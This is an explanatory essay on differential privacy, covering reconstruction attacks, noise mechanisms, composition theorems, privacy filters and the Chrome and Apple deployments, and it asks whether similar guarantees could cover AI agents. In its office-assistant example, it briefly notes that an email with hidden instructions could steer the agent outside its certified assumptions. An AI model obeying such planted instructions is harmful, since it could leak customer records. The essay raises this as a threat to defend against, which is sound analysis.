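# What made differential privacy deployable, and whether guarantees for AI agents could follow

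## What differential privacy promises, and what a promise about an agent would need

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) gave the first definition. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now describes it as a relatively mature technology, with large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among its users. AI agents are systems that pursue a task by taking actions and reading the results. The people who build and oversee them would like a comparable guarantee, with a proof or at least a good argument that an agent's probability of doing harm is below a stated number. Whether they can have one depends partly on what made the privacy guarantee work.

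### Too many accurate answers

Exact answers to enough questions reveal the data behind them. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask only for totals. Dwork and Roth (2014) give the simplest example of how this can fail in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Someone who knows that Mr X is in the database asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X have it. Each question covers a large group, but the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr X has the trait. The hospital could refuse suspicious pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and if researchers can phrase their questions freely enough, there may be no algorithm that catches every such pair.

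In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding a little noise to a database's answers is not enough to protect privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) presents the result as follows. A database holds n people. The attacker already knows the ordinary facts about each person and wants to learn one secret bit per person, such as whether they have a certain disease. The attacker may ask only how many people with given ordinary attributes have the secret bit set to 1, and every answer may be wrong by up to αn, where α is a fraction such as 5%.

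In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks all 2ⁿ questions of this kind, then picks any assignment of secret bits that fits every answer to within the error, αn. Any such assignment is wrong about at most 4αn people, so with 5% error the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secrets. To see why, suppose the assignment were wrong about more than 4αn people. Then there would be a group of more than 2αn people whose true bit is 1 and whose assigned bit is 0, or the other way round. One of the attacker's questions counts exactly that group, and its true count and assigned count would differ by more than 2αn. No answer can be within αn of both, so the attacker would have rejected the assignment.

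Nobody can ask 2ⁿ questions of a real database. The second version needs only a number of random questions roughly proportional to n, and it uses a standard optimization method (linear programming) to find data that fit the answers. However, it requires more accurate answers, with an error well below √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000, or a tenth of a percent of the population, so an office that answered millions of varied counts to within a few dozen people would reveal most of the secrets.

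The result does not apply to some families of questions, such as histograms, which an office can answer more accurately without exposing the data in this way. Preventing reconstruction is also not enough to ensure privacy. Cohen and colleagues point out that if a hospital published a random half of its records in full, nobody could reconstruct three quarters of the database, but the hospital would not be providing any meaningful privacy.

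Removing names from records leaves details such as zip code, date of birth and sex, which together often identify one person. Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical records by matching such details to the voter roll. Another method groups records so that each person shares these details with several others, but it fails once a second release covers the same people. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of an employer who knows Alice's age, her zip code and that she visited two hospitals. The employer finds four possible records for her in one hospital's table and six in the other's, and AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both sets.

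### The definition

Dwork and colleagues did not try to list the attacks and block them. They limited how far the probability of any output could depend on one person. Write D for a database and D′ for the same database with one person's data added, removed or altered. Write M for the mechanism, the randomized procedure that turns confidential data into a published output. In its now standard form, the definition calls M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of databases and every set S of possible outputs,

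Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The data are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. S can be any set of outputs, such as all tables with a published count above 400, or all tables that would lead Alice's insurer to raise her premium. The bound works in both directions because D and D′ can swap places.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all. At 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 11%, at 0.5 by about 65%, and at 1 by a factor of 2.7. In the graduate course *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, Geambasu gives the example of a company's terms and conditions, where a user who accepts an ε of 0.1 raises their privacy risk by at most 11%. In the insurer example, if Alice's premium would have a 5% chance of rising without her data in the study, it has at most an 8.2% chance of rising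 with her data included, at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.

The 2006 paper had only ε. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, credit the version with delta (δ) to another paper, by Dwork, Kenthapadi, McSherry, Mironov and Naor. Delta is a small additive allowance for outputs on which the ratio fails, and it has to be very small. For example, a mechanism could pick one of n people at random and publish that person's whole record. Altering Alice's data changes the output only if the mechanism picks Alice, which happens with probability 1/n. So the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes somebody. Dwork and colleagues used the same example to explain why they bounded the ratio of probabilities rather than the difference between them. Geambasu's rule of thumb is to set δ at 1/n², while Kasiviswanathan and Smith show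 that the guarantee stays meaningful for δ below about ε²/n. For a million people and ε = 0.5, those values are one in a trillion and one in four million.

Differential privacy requires randomness. If a deterministic procedure gives different outputs on two databases, we can turn the first database into the second one person at a time, and at some step changing a single person's data will change the output. An attacker who knows everyone else's data can then work out that person's data from the output.

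Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning facts about a group and applying them to its members. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example of a health insurer that learns from a clinical study that smoking causes lung disease, and raises premiums for smokers. Alice smokes, so she pays more, but this does not break the promise of differential privacy because she would have paid more whether or not she took part. A stronger promise, that nobody learns anything about Alice from the study, would rule out every informative study.

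The promise also weakens for groups. With δ = 0, an ε for one person becomes kε for k people, so a household of four under ε = 0.5 has a joint ε of 2, and the ratio of output probabilities can reach 7.4. Someone also has to decide what counts as one entry. A film recommendation service could report the same ε whether it protects each rating or a customer's entire viewing history, though these are very different guarantees.

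### One count, worked through

How much noise a mechanism must add depends on the query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the exact answer. Say a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, and the true number is 412. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

The Laplace mechanism, from the 2006 paper, adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where b is the scale. The mechanism sets b to the sensitivity divided by ε. With a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 0.5, the clinic needs a scale of 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8.

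To see why this is the right amount, suppose the clinic publishes 415. If the true count is 412, the noise was 3, which has a density proportional to e^(−3/2). If one diabetic patient had stayed away, the true count would be 411 and the noise 4, which has a density proportional to e^(−4/2). The ratio of the first density to the second is e^0.5, exactly the limit. Any other published number gives a ratio between e^(−0.5) and e^0.5, because changing the true count by 1 changes its distance from the published number by at most 1.

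About 95% of the time, the published figure falls within 6 of the truth. The noise would be the same size for a count of 40 or 400,000, so the method suits large populations. Dwork and Roth calculate the error from publishing how many participants in the 2010 census had each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name, so the sensitivity of the whole list is still 1, and at ε = 1 there is a 95% chance that no count is off by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million.

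Counting both the people with brown eyes and the people taller than six feet has a sensitivity of 2, since one person can be in both counts. A total of incomes has no finite sensitivity unless the incomes are capped, and capping them distorts the total. Sensitivity also depends on how neighbouring databases are defined. Dwork and colleagues gave a histogram a sensitivity of 2 because they defined neighbours by altering a record, which moves a person from one bin to another. The textbook defines them by adding or removing a person, which gives a sensitivity of 1.

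Noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 is far below √n for any sizeable database, so Dinur and Nissim's attack would still work against a clinic that answered enough such questions. This doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee, because the ε of 0.5 covers only one count, and each further count about the same patients adds its own ε to the total.

### Why outside knowledge and later processing do not matter

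The definition does not mention the attacker. An attacker might know every record in the clinic except Alice's and think there is a 50% chance that she has diabetes, which is odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the published count multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two output probabilities, which is at most e^0.5. The odds rise to at most 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) surveys results of this kind for such an attacker, which the literature calls a strong adversary.

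An attacker who knows less is harder to deal with because they can learn a lot from the study itself. The insurer who had never connected smoking with lung disease changes its view of Alice enormously. So Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare two conclusions the attacker might reach, one from the real output and one from an output computed with a default value in place of Alice's record. They prove that the two conclusions stay close when ε is small, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. The result holds even if those beliefs came from voter rolls, gossip or another hospital's tables, including tables not yet published.

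Later processing is simpler, because it leaves the guarantee unchanged. Let f be anything that someone does to the published output without going back to the confidential data, such as rounding it, replacing a negative count with zero, or feeding it into a pricing model. For any set S of final results, let T be the set of published outputs that f turns into something in S. The final result is in S exactly when the published output is in T, and the definition already bounds the probability of T, so the same ε and δ carry over. This step lets the guarantee cover Alice's premium, since the insurer's decision is one such f. A statistics office can also tidy up its noisy tables without weakening privacy, as long as it doesn't look at the originals to do it.

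### An office assistant

As an example, a company gives an AI office assistant access to its customer database and mail system. The agent reads customer records, writes notes and sends email. A step is one action and its result, such as opening a record and reading its contents. An episode is the agent's whole run on one task, such as dealing with the week's complaints. In this example, an episode lasts 100 steps.

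A harm needs a definition that someone can check against a log of the episode. "The assistant mishandles customer data" is too vague. "The assistant sends an email containing details from one customer's record to anyone other than that customer or a member of staff" is better, though it still leaves open whether a paraphrase counts. The company might care about the probability of at least one such email, or about an amount, such as the number of customers exposed.

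A safety certificate is a checkable statement that bounds the probability or amount of a defined harm under stated assumptions. The assistant's certificate might state that in an episode of at most 100 steps, with this version of the model, these tools and ordinary customer mail, the probability of a misdirected record is at most 1 in 1,000. If the company has declared 1 in 1,000 acceptable, that figure is its risk budget, α.

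The unit a guarantee covers matters as much for agents as it does for privacy. If the chance of harm were 1 in 1,000 at each step, and steps failed independently, nearly 10% of episodes would contain a harm. The assumptions matter too, because a guarantee that assumes ordinary customer mail would not cover a message with hidden instructions for the assistant, and anyone can send the company such a message.

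### Six features to look for

Differential privacy spread only partly because of its mathematics. Six features seem to have mattered, and each is worth looking for in a guarantee about an agent.

- *A promise relative to a baseline.* Differential privacy compares the output with Alice's data to the output without it. Nobody has to work out how much harm a published table does in total. For the office assistant the baseline might be an older system that the company already trusts.
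- *Validity whatever the adversary knows.* The proofs contain no assumption about what an attacker has read or will read. The assistant's adversary may know how the assistant works, and can also write some of its input.
- *A theorem for adding up losses.* In the basic version the epsilons and deltas of separate releases simply add. The assistant would need some way to get from a bound on one step to a bound on 100.
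- *One number that someone sets and spends.* Dwork and colleagues described ε as "chosen by policy", and already used the phrase "privacy budget" for what a sequence of queries uses up. No theorem supplies the right value, so a person or a committee has to choose it and answer for the choice.
- *Software and tests that implement it.* Geambasu lists free libraries from Google and IBM for ordinary statistics, and two more, TensorFlow Privacy and Opacus, for training models. A correct theorem is no help if the code is wrong. Ilya Mironov found that the way computers round numbers can make an output possible on D and impossible on D′, which destroys the guarantee, and proposed a fix. Buyers need help as well: Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for NIST, give organizations a way to assess vendors' claims, with Python notebooks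 to go with it.
- *An institution with a reason to adopt it.* The Census Bureau carried out a large reconstruction attack of its own in 2018, which Cohen and colleagues give as the motive for its use of differential privacy in the 2020 census. For the office assistant, the institution might be a company that is liable for leaked records, or that company's insurer or regulator.

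## How privacy losses add up: the composition theorems

After a clinic publishes its diabetes count, researchers will want the count by age, sex and zip code, and they will want it again next year. Answers that are harmless separately can expose someone when combined, as the two questions about Mr X did. Composition theorems turn the privacy guarantees for separate releases into one guarantee for all of them.

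### Basic composition

Suppose the clinic answers k questions with k mechanisms, each with fresh noise, and the i-th mechanism is ε_i-differentially private. Write P for the probabilities of the outputs when Alice's data is in the database, and Q for the probabilities when it is not. Since the noise is independent, the probability of a whole list of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so

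P(y₁, …, y_k) / Q(y₁, …, y_k) = P₁(y₁)/Q₁(y₁) × … × P_k(y_k)/Q_k(y_k) ≤ e^(ε₁ + … + ε_k)

The ratios multiply, so the epsilons add. If the mechanisms also have deltas, those add as well.

At ε = 0.1 per count, 100 counts have a total ε of 10. The ratio of probabilities can then reach about 22,000, which gives almost no protection. The clinic could instead fix the total at ε = 1 and give each count 0.01, but the Laplace noise on each count would then have a standard deviation of 141, which is large compared with the true count of 412 diabetic patients. Under basic composition with a fixed total ε, the noise on each answer grows in proportion to the number of answers.

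*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no better bound exists for a guarantee that must hold for every possible output. Suppose Alice belongs to all 100 groups, and every published count is at or above the true one. Then each ratio is exactly e^0.1 and the product is exactly e^10. But this happens only if all 100 noise values are positive, which has a probability of 2^(−100), or about 1 in 10³⁰, so the clinic's bound is set by an event that will practically never happen.

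### The privacy loss as a random variable

To take advantage of this, we need to look at how the ratio varies from one output to the next. The privacy loss of an output y is

L(y) = ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where y is drawn from P. An attacker who sees y multiplies the odds that Alice's data was used by e^L. A positive loss is evidence that it was, and a negative loss is misleading evidence that it was not. Under ε-differential privacy, L always lies between −ε and ε. When the clinic answers several questions, the losses add, because the logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum.

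For example, in randomized response, an old survey technique, someone answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 52.5% and falsely with probability 47.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.1, so the privacy loss is +0.1 after a truthful answer and −0.1 after a false one. The average loss is 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum. Over 100 such answers, the total loss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are truthful, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸.

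*Boosting and Differential Privacy* (Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, 2010) proved that the mean privacy loss of any ε-differentially private mechanism is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small.

1. The mean loss is the sum of P(y)·L(y) over all outputs. The same sum with Q in place of P is never positive, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and under Q the average of P/Q is 1.
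2. So the mean loss is at most the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))·L(y).
3. The size of L(y) is at most ε. The larger of P(y) and Q(y) is at most e^ε times the smaller, so their difference is at most (e^ε − 1) times the smaller.
4. The smaller values sum to at most 1, which leaves ε(e^ε − 1).

The third step works only if the ratio is bounded in both directions. Suppose some output has a 10% chance without Alice's data and never occurs with it, while every other output becomes 1.11 times as likely with her data. P is never more than 1.11 times Q, but Q/P has no upper bound. The loss is 0.105 every time, with no negative losses to offset it, so the mean equals the maximum and the total over 100 releases is always 10.5.

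In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Rothblum (2016) halved the earlier bound on the mean privacy loss. Steinke proves that the mean is at most ε²/2. At ε = 0.1 this is 0.005, almost exactly the mean loss of randomized response.

### The advanced composition theorem

The remaining task is to show that the total loss rarely strays far above its mean. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used Azuma's inequality, which covers sums whose steps may depend on earlier steps, as long as each step has a limited range. Here each loss lies in a range of width 2ε. The probability that the total exceeds the sum of its means by more than t is therefore at most

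exp( −t² / (2kε²) )

Setting this equal to a small number δ′ and solving for t gives t = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)). Adding the k means gives the theorem:

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With probability at least 1 − δ′, the total loss is at most ε′. This implies (ε′, δ′)-differential privacy. For any set S of outputs, the outputs in S with a loss of at most ε′ have a combined probability of at most e^ε′ times the probability of S without Alice's data, and the rest have a combined probability of at most δ′. If each of the k mechanisms has its own δ, the total δ is kδ + δ′.

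For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ′) is 13.8. The first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.05, so ε′ is about 6.3. The limit on the ratio falls from 22,000 to about 550, with a one-in-a-million chance that the loss exceeds the bound. The guarantee is still weak, but the saving grows with the number of queries because the first term grows only with √k.

The formula does not always improve on the simple sum. At ε = 0.1 and this δ′, the simple sum is smaller for up to 34 queries, and at ε = 1 it is always smaller because e − 1 is greater than 1. Both bounds are valid, so a data holder can use whichever is smaller.

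### What ρ measures

The derivation above fixes δ′ at the outset and keeps only the worst case and the mean of each loss. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, keeps more information in a single number, ρ. It comes from Bun and Steinke (2016), in a paper also titled *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, who simplified Dwork and Rothblum's idea. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring databases and every t ≥ 0,

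E[ e^(tL) ] ≤ e^( t(t+1)ρ )

The right-hand side is the exact value for a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so ρ measures both the size and spread of the privacy loss. At ρ = 0.5, the privacy loss has the same upper-tail bound as a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

The exponential makes composition easy. If losses are independent, the average of e^(tL) for their sum is the product of the separate averages, so the ρ values add. To turn a total into the usual terms, Steinke gives

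ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

An ε-differentially private query has a ρ of at most ε²/2, or 0.005 at ε = 0.1. One hundred such queries have a total ρ of at most 0.5, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives an overall ε of 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8. A tighter conversion, also in Steinke's chapter, lowers this to about 5.2.

Here is the total ε for different numbers of queries, each at ε = 0.1. The last two columns use δ = 10⁻⁶ and the simpler conversion.

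| Queries | Basic composition | Advanced composition | zCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |

No accounting method gives a useful privacy guarantee for 1,000 queries at ε = 0.1 each. To get one, the clinic would have to add more noise to every answer.

Practitioners moved to ρ in large part because of Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a normal distribution. Its privacy loss has no maximum, so it satisfies no finite ε with δ = 0. But the loss also follows a normal distribution, which ρ describes exactly. For a query of sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a variance of 200. If the clinic uses Gaussian noise with the same variance for each of its 100 counts, the total ρ is 0.25. The simple conversion then gives an ε of about 4.0, and Steinke's exact formula for Gaussian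 noise gives about 3.3.

Converting each answer's privacy loss to an ε and a δ before adding the losses up would waste much of this gain. Bun and Steinke note that even for a series of Gaussian answers, the advanced composition theorem gives an ε that is too large by a factor of roughly √(ln(1/δ)), which is about 3.7 when δ is one in a million.

The clinic planned to publish 100 counts under a total ε of 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, it can do so using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 53, whereas basic composition required 141. For 10,000 counts, the figures are about 535 and 14,000. The noise now grows with the square root of the number of questions. A data holder who answers n questions under a fixed budget adds noise of roughly √n or more, which is about the level at which Dinur and Nissim's attack stops working.

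A fixed ρ also limits ε at every δ. With ρ = 0.5, ε is 5.8 at a δ of one in a million and 6.9 at one in a billion, so the chance of a large loss falls off quickly. No finite ρ holds for the mechanism that publishes one random person's whole record, because that mechanism's privacy loss is sometimes infinite.

Rényi differential privacy is a more flexible version of the same idea. Instead of one ρ for every t, it allows a separate bound at each t. By convention the literature labels these bounds by their order, α = t + 1, and the bounded quantity is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

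D_α = ln( E[ e^((α−1)L) ] ) / (α − 1)

A program that tracks privacy loss, known as an accountant, keeps a running total of these values for each of several orders and updates the totals after each query. At the end, it computes D_α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) for each order, where D_α is the total for that order, and reports the smallest result as ε. For the 100 queries, the best order is about 6.3, and ε is again 5.8.

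The extra detail helps when a single ρ describes the privacy loss poorly, such as when a training algorithm uses a small random sample of the data at each step. Lécuyer (2021), in *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy*, attributes the method's adoption in Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy to its tighter and more intuitive accounting.

### The exact optimum, and why it is hard to compute

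All these figures are upper bounds. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, studied the smallest total that is valid for every set of mechanisms with the given epsilons and deltas. They built on Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, who showed that randomized response is the worst case. Anyone can reproduce the output of an ε-differentially private mechanism on two neighbouring databases by processing a single randomized response at the same ε, and processing cannot weaken privacy.

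If all the queries have the same ε, the total loss depends only on how many responses were truthful. With 100 queries there are 101 possibilities, which a computer can add up almost instantly. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the optimal total is about 4.8. In their own comparisons, Murtagh and Vadhan found that the optimal formula gave totals 30–40% below those of the 2010 theorem.

With unequal epsilons, it matters which responses were truthful, so the formula has a term for every subset of the queries, or about 10³⁰ terms for 100 queries. Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the exact result is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, so an efficient exact method almost certainly does not exist.

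An approximation is enough in practice, and they supplied a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the user wants. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. A user who cares most about one statistic can move budget to it and see how the accuracy of the others changes.

Worst-case formulas still don't use what is known about the actual noise. Newer accountants start from the full distribution of each mechanism's privacy loss. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. The accountant rounds each loss to a point on a fine grid, transforms the distributions, multiplies the transforms and inverts the result.

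Rounding errors can overstate the privacy, so Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*, derived strict lower and upper bounds on the true values of ε and δ. They found that the more exact accounting allowed up to 75% less noise variance at the same level of privacy. Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT*, extended the method to sequences of different mechanisms. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) describes an accountant that stores a formula for each mechanism and computes numerical values only at the end, so users don't have to choose a grid before they know the queries.

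Treating the total loss as normally distributed, by the central limit theorem, would be simpler, but Steinke points out that the standard bound on the error of this approximation is on the order of 1/√k for k queries. For 100 queries that is about 0.1, which is too large to be useful if δ has to be one in a million.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

A researcher who sees a surprisingly high diabetes count will want to break it down by age. The second question then depends on the noise in the first answer, so the two privacy losses are no longer independent.

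The theorems still hold when the researcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. In the proof of basic composition, we replace each probability with the probability given all the answers so far. Every ratio is still at most e^ε_i, because the i-th mechanism is private whichever question the researcher chose. Azuma's inequality already allows for dependent steps, and Steinke proves that ρ values add in the same way.

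Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan stated the result as a game. In each round, an adversary picks a private mechanism and two neighbouring databases, one with Bob's real data and one with junk in its place, and sees the mechanism's output for one of the two. The outputs come either from the real-data database in every round or from the junk one in every round. The adversary can use everything seen so far to plan the next round, and the theorem limits how well they can tell which databases the outputs come from. The databases can be different in each round, so the result covers those held by Bob's hospital, employer and phone company over his whole life.

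### Choosing ε along the way

The game still requires the number of rounds and the ε for each one to be fixed before it begins, but analysts make these choices as they see results. Someone who finds that one more query will settle the matter would like to use the rest of the privacy budget on it, while someone with unclear results might prefer many queries with a small ε each.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to address this case. In one example, an analyst keeps asking questions until a noisy answer passes some threshold. No one can state a total ε in advance, because the process might never end. If it stops after 100 queries, the question is whether the analyst can apply the composition theorems as though 100 had been planned from the start.

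Basic composition holds even if the analyst uses earlier results to decide when to stop, because the total loss on every possible path is at most the sum of the epsilons. The advanced composition formula can fail in this setting. It makes a large loss unlikely at one fixed time, but an analyst who can stop at any time gets many chances to stop when the loss is high. Rogers and colleagues showed that the formula fails against an adversary who stops as soon as the loss is unusually large.

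A privacy filter enforces a budget that the data holder sets in advance. Before each query, it checks whether the new ε still fits and halts the process if it does not. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports an upper bound on the privacy loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound must be correct at every moment.

The odometer is the harder tool to build. Rogers and colleagues proved that no odometer can match the advanced theorem in all cases, although theirs falls short by a factor of at most about √(ln ln n) for a database of n people. The gap nearly disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n. Even with a million people and a δ of one in a million, the gap is only about 9%, ignoring constants.

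Their filter had the right growth rate but large constants. Its formula requires a budget of about 8.7 to allow 100 queries at ε = 0.1 with δ = 10⁻⁶. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, reduced this to 5.8, the same as the zCDP figure for a plan fixed in advance. The new filter adds ε²/2 for each query and stops before the total exceeds a chosen ρ.

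The filter works because, for every t > 0, the quantity e^(tL − t(t+1)R) has an average of at most 1 however the analyst chooses the queries. Here L is the privacy loss so far, and R is the amount of the budget ρ used so far. Stopping early cannot raise the average. The filter keeps R from exceeding ρ, so when the process ends, the average of e^(tL) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ), which is the definition of ρ-zCDP.

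An analyst with a privacy budget of ρ = 0.5 who has made 50 queries at ε = 0.1 has used 0.25 of it. The remaining 0.25 is enough for one query at ε = 0.7 or 200 queries at ε = 0.05, and the analyst can decide after seeing the first 50 answers.

The most exact accountants are harder to use when analysts choose parameters as they go. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that tracks the full distribution of the privacy loss and stops when the total would exceed the budget. The paper shows that this filter can fail, because there is often no single ranking of loss distributions from better to worse. One query may have a lower typical loss but a greater chance of a very large one. An adversary can choose between such queries based on earlier answers and produce a mixture that exceeds the budget, even though every individual path stays within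 it. The true ε and δ exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically, but a data holder who wants the exact guarantee has to fix the plan in advance or go back to a cruder measure such as ρ. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes Rényi accounting as the current state of the art for parameters chosen along the way.

### A bound for every step and a record of every step

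All of these theorems start from a proven bound on the privacy loss at each step, which has to hold whatever happened in earlier steps. For a noisy count, the proof takes a few lines, because the data holder designed the noise and knows the sensitivity. Measuring the average loss over many trials would not be enough, because an adaptive analyst can steer towards the cases where the loss is highest. Such a bound would be much harder to prove for each action of an AI agent.

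The total privacy loss is also valid only if it includes every output that depends on the data. If the clinic publishes 100 noisy counts and one exact count of the same patients, the privacy loss from the exact count can be infinite, in which case no finite ε covers the collection. If an analyst looks at the raw data to decide which age bands to use, that choice is also an output with no ε, though it may be easier to overlook than a published table.

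Composition holds even when organizations don't coordinate, as Steinke points out. If Alice's hospital and her employer each publish under ε = 1, her total privacy loss is at most 2, even if neither has heard of the other. But each knows only its own share of that loss. A privacy budget limits what one data holder releases, and nobody tracks Alice's total across data holders.

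## Browsers, phones and language models: differential privacy in companies

The clinic in the earlier examples holds its patients' true records and adds noise only to what it publishes, so the patients have to trust it. Google and Apple wanted statistics from the browsers and phones of millions of people without collecting the raw data. Both used local differential privacy, in which each device adds noise to its own data before sending anything.

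### Chrome and the two coins

Local noise goes back to randomized response, the survey technique from the previous section. For example, in a survey that asks whether people have ever taken a bribe, each person flips a coin in secret. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who has taken a bribe says yes 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

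If 10,000 people take part and 1,000 of them have taken a bribe, we expect about 750 yeses from the bribe-takers and 2,250 from everyone else, or 30% in total. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives a formula for undoing the effect of the coins, 2(Y − 0.25), where Y is the share of yeses. Here it gives 2(0.30 − 0.25), which is the correct 10%.

The estimate is much less accurate than the clinic's counts. The coins alone give it a standard deviation of about 87 people, while a trusted clinic could publish the same count at the same ε with a standard deviation of 1.3. With a million people, the local estimate's standard deviation grows to 866, while the clinic's stays at 1.3. At a stricter ε of 0.1, the local estimate for 10,000 people has a standard deviation of about 1,000, as large as the number of bribe-takers.

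In return, nobody has to trust the collector with the true answers. A hacker or a curious employee would find only randomized ones. People still have to trust the software that randomizes their answers.

Google built RAPPOR on this idea and deployed it in Chrome, for users who had agreed to send usage statistics. Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage without the user's consent, and Google wanted to know which pages were involved. Daily reports are a problem for simple coin flips, because the noise averages out. If 75 of one person's 100 answers are yes, Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that the chance of the truth being no is about 1.4 in 10²⁴. So RAPPOR randomizes twice:

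1. The browser turns the homepage's address into a row of 128 bits. Two hash functions choose which bits to set to 1, and the rest are 0.
2. With probability 75%, the browser replaces each bit with a fair coin flip. It saves the resulting row and uses it for every later report on that homepage.
3. For each report, the browser randomizes the saved row again. It sends a 1 with probability 75% where the saved bit is 1, and with probability 50% where the saved bit is 0.

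Without the third step, the saved row could be used to track the browser. Someone who collects reports for years can eventually work out the saved row, but that row is already noisy. Each saved bit has a 62.5% chance of matching the true bit and a 37.5% chance of differing, a ratio of 5/3. Two addresses differ in at most four bits, so the overall ratio is at most (5/3)⁴, an ε of about 2.04. That limit holds for any number of reports on the same homepage. For a single report, ε is 0.53.

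About 14 million browsers reported each day. Erlingsson and colleagues checked 8,616 candidate addresses and found 31 unexpected homepage domains, though they could detect a domain only if it had at least roughly 14,000 users. Rarer values take far more data to detect. At ε = ln 3, detecting a value that 1% of people have takes a million reports, and one that 0.1% have takes 100 million.

The lifetime limit covers only a value that stays the same. A user who changes their homepage gets a new saved row with its own ε. In an extreme case, a system that collected each person's age in days every day would get a new value each time, and the reports together would reveal the age. Chrome has since stopped using RAPPOR.

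### Apple's daily budget

In June 2016 Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy to learn which emoji and new words people type, among other things. It did not publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the settings by decompiling the software and watching it run.

They found that the settings allowed two new words a day at ε = 2 each, ten links into apps at ε = 1 each, and one emoji and one search item at ε = 1 each, for a daily total of 16. Not every feature was active, so the actual daily loss could reach only 6 on a Mac and 14 on an iPhone.

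The software added to the privacy budget every day and carried over any unused amount. Tang and colleagues give the example of someone who uses no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The software would send ten of them on one day and ten the next. Over a year, the four features could use a total ε of 5,840. Tighter accounting still leaves the guarantee weak. One emoji a day at ε = 1 adds up to 365 over a year under basic composition, and the zCDP formula only reduces this to about 283 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

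A privacy budget that resets periodically limits how fast someone loses privacy, but their total loss keeps growing for as long as they use the phone. To limit the lifetime loss, a system must eventually stop collecting reports or reuse old noise in them, as RAPPOR does.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what an ε of 14 a day would mean. Suppose someone has a one-in-a-million medical condition and their phone reports it daily. The first report can multiply the odds that they have it by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, from one in a million to roughly even. After the second report, the company is practically certain that they have it.

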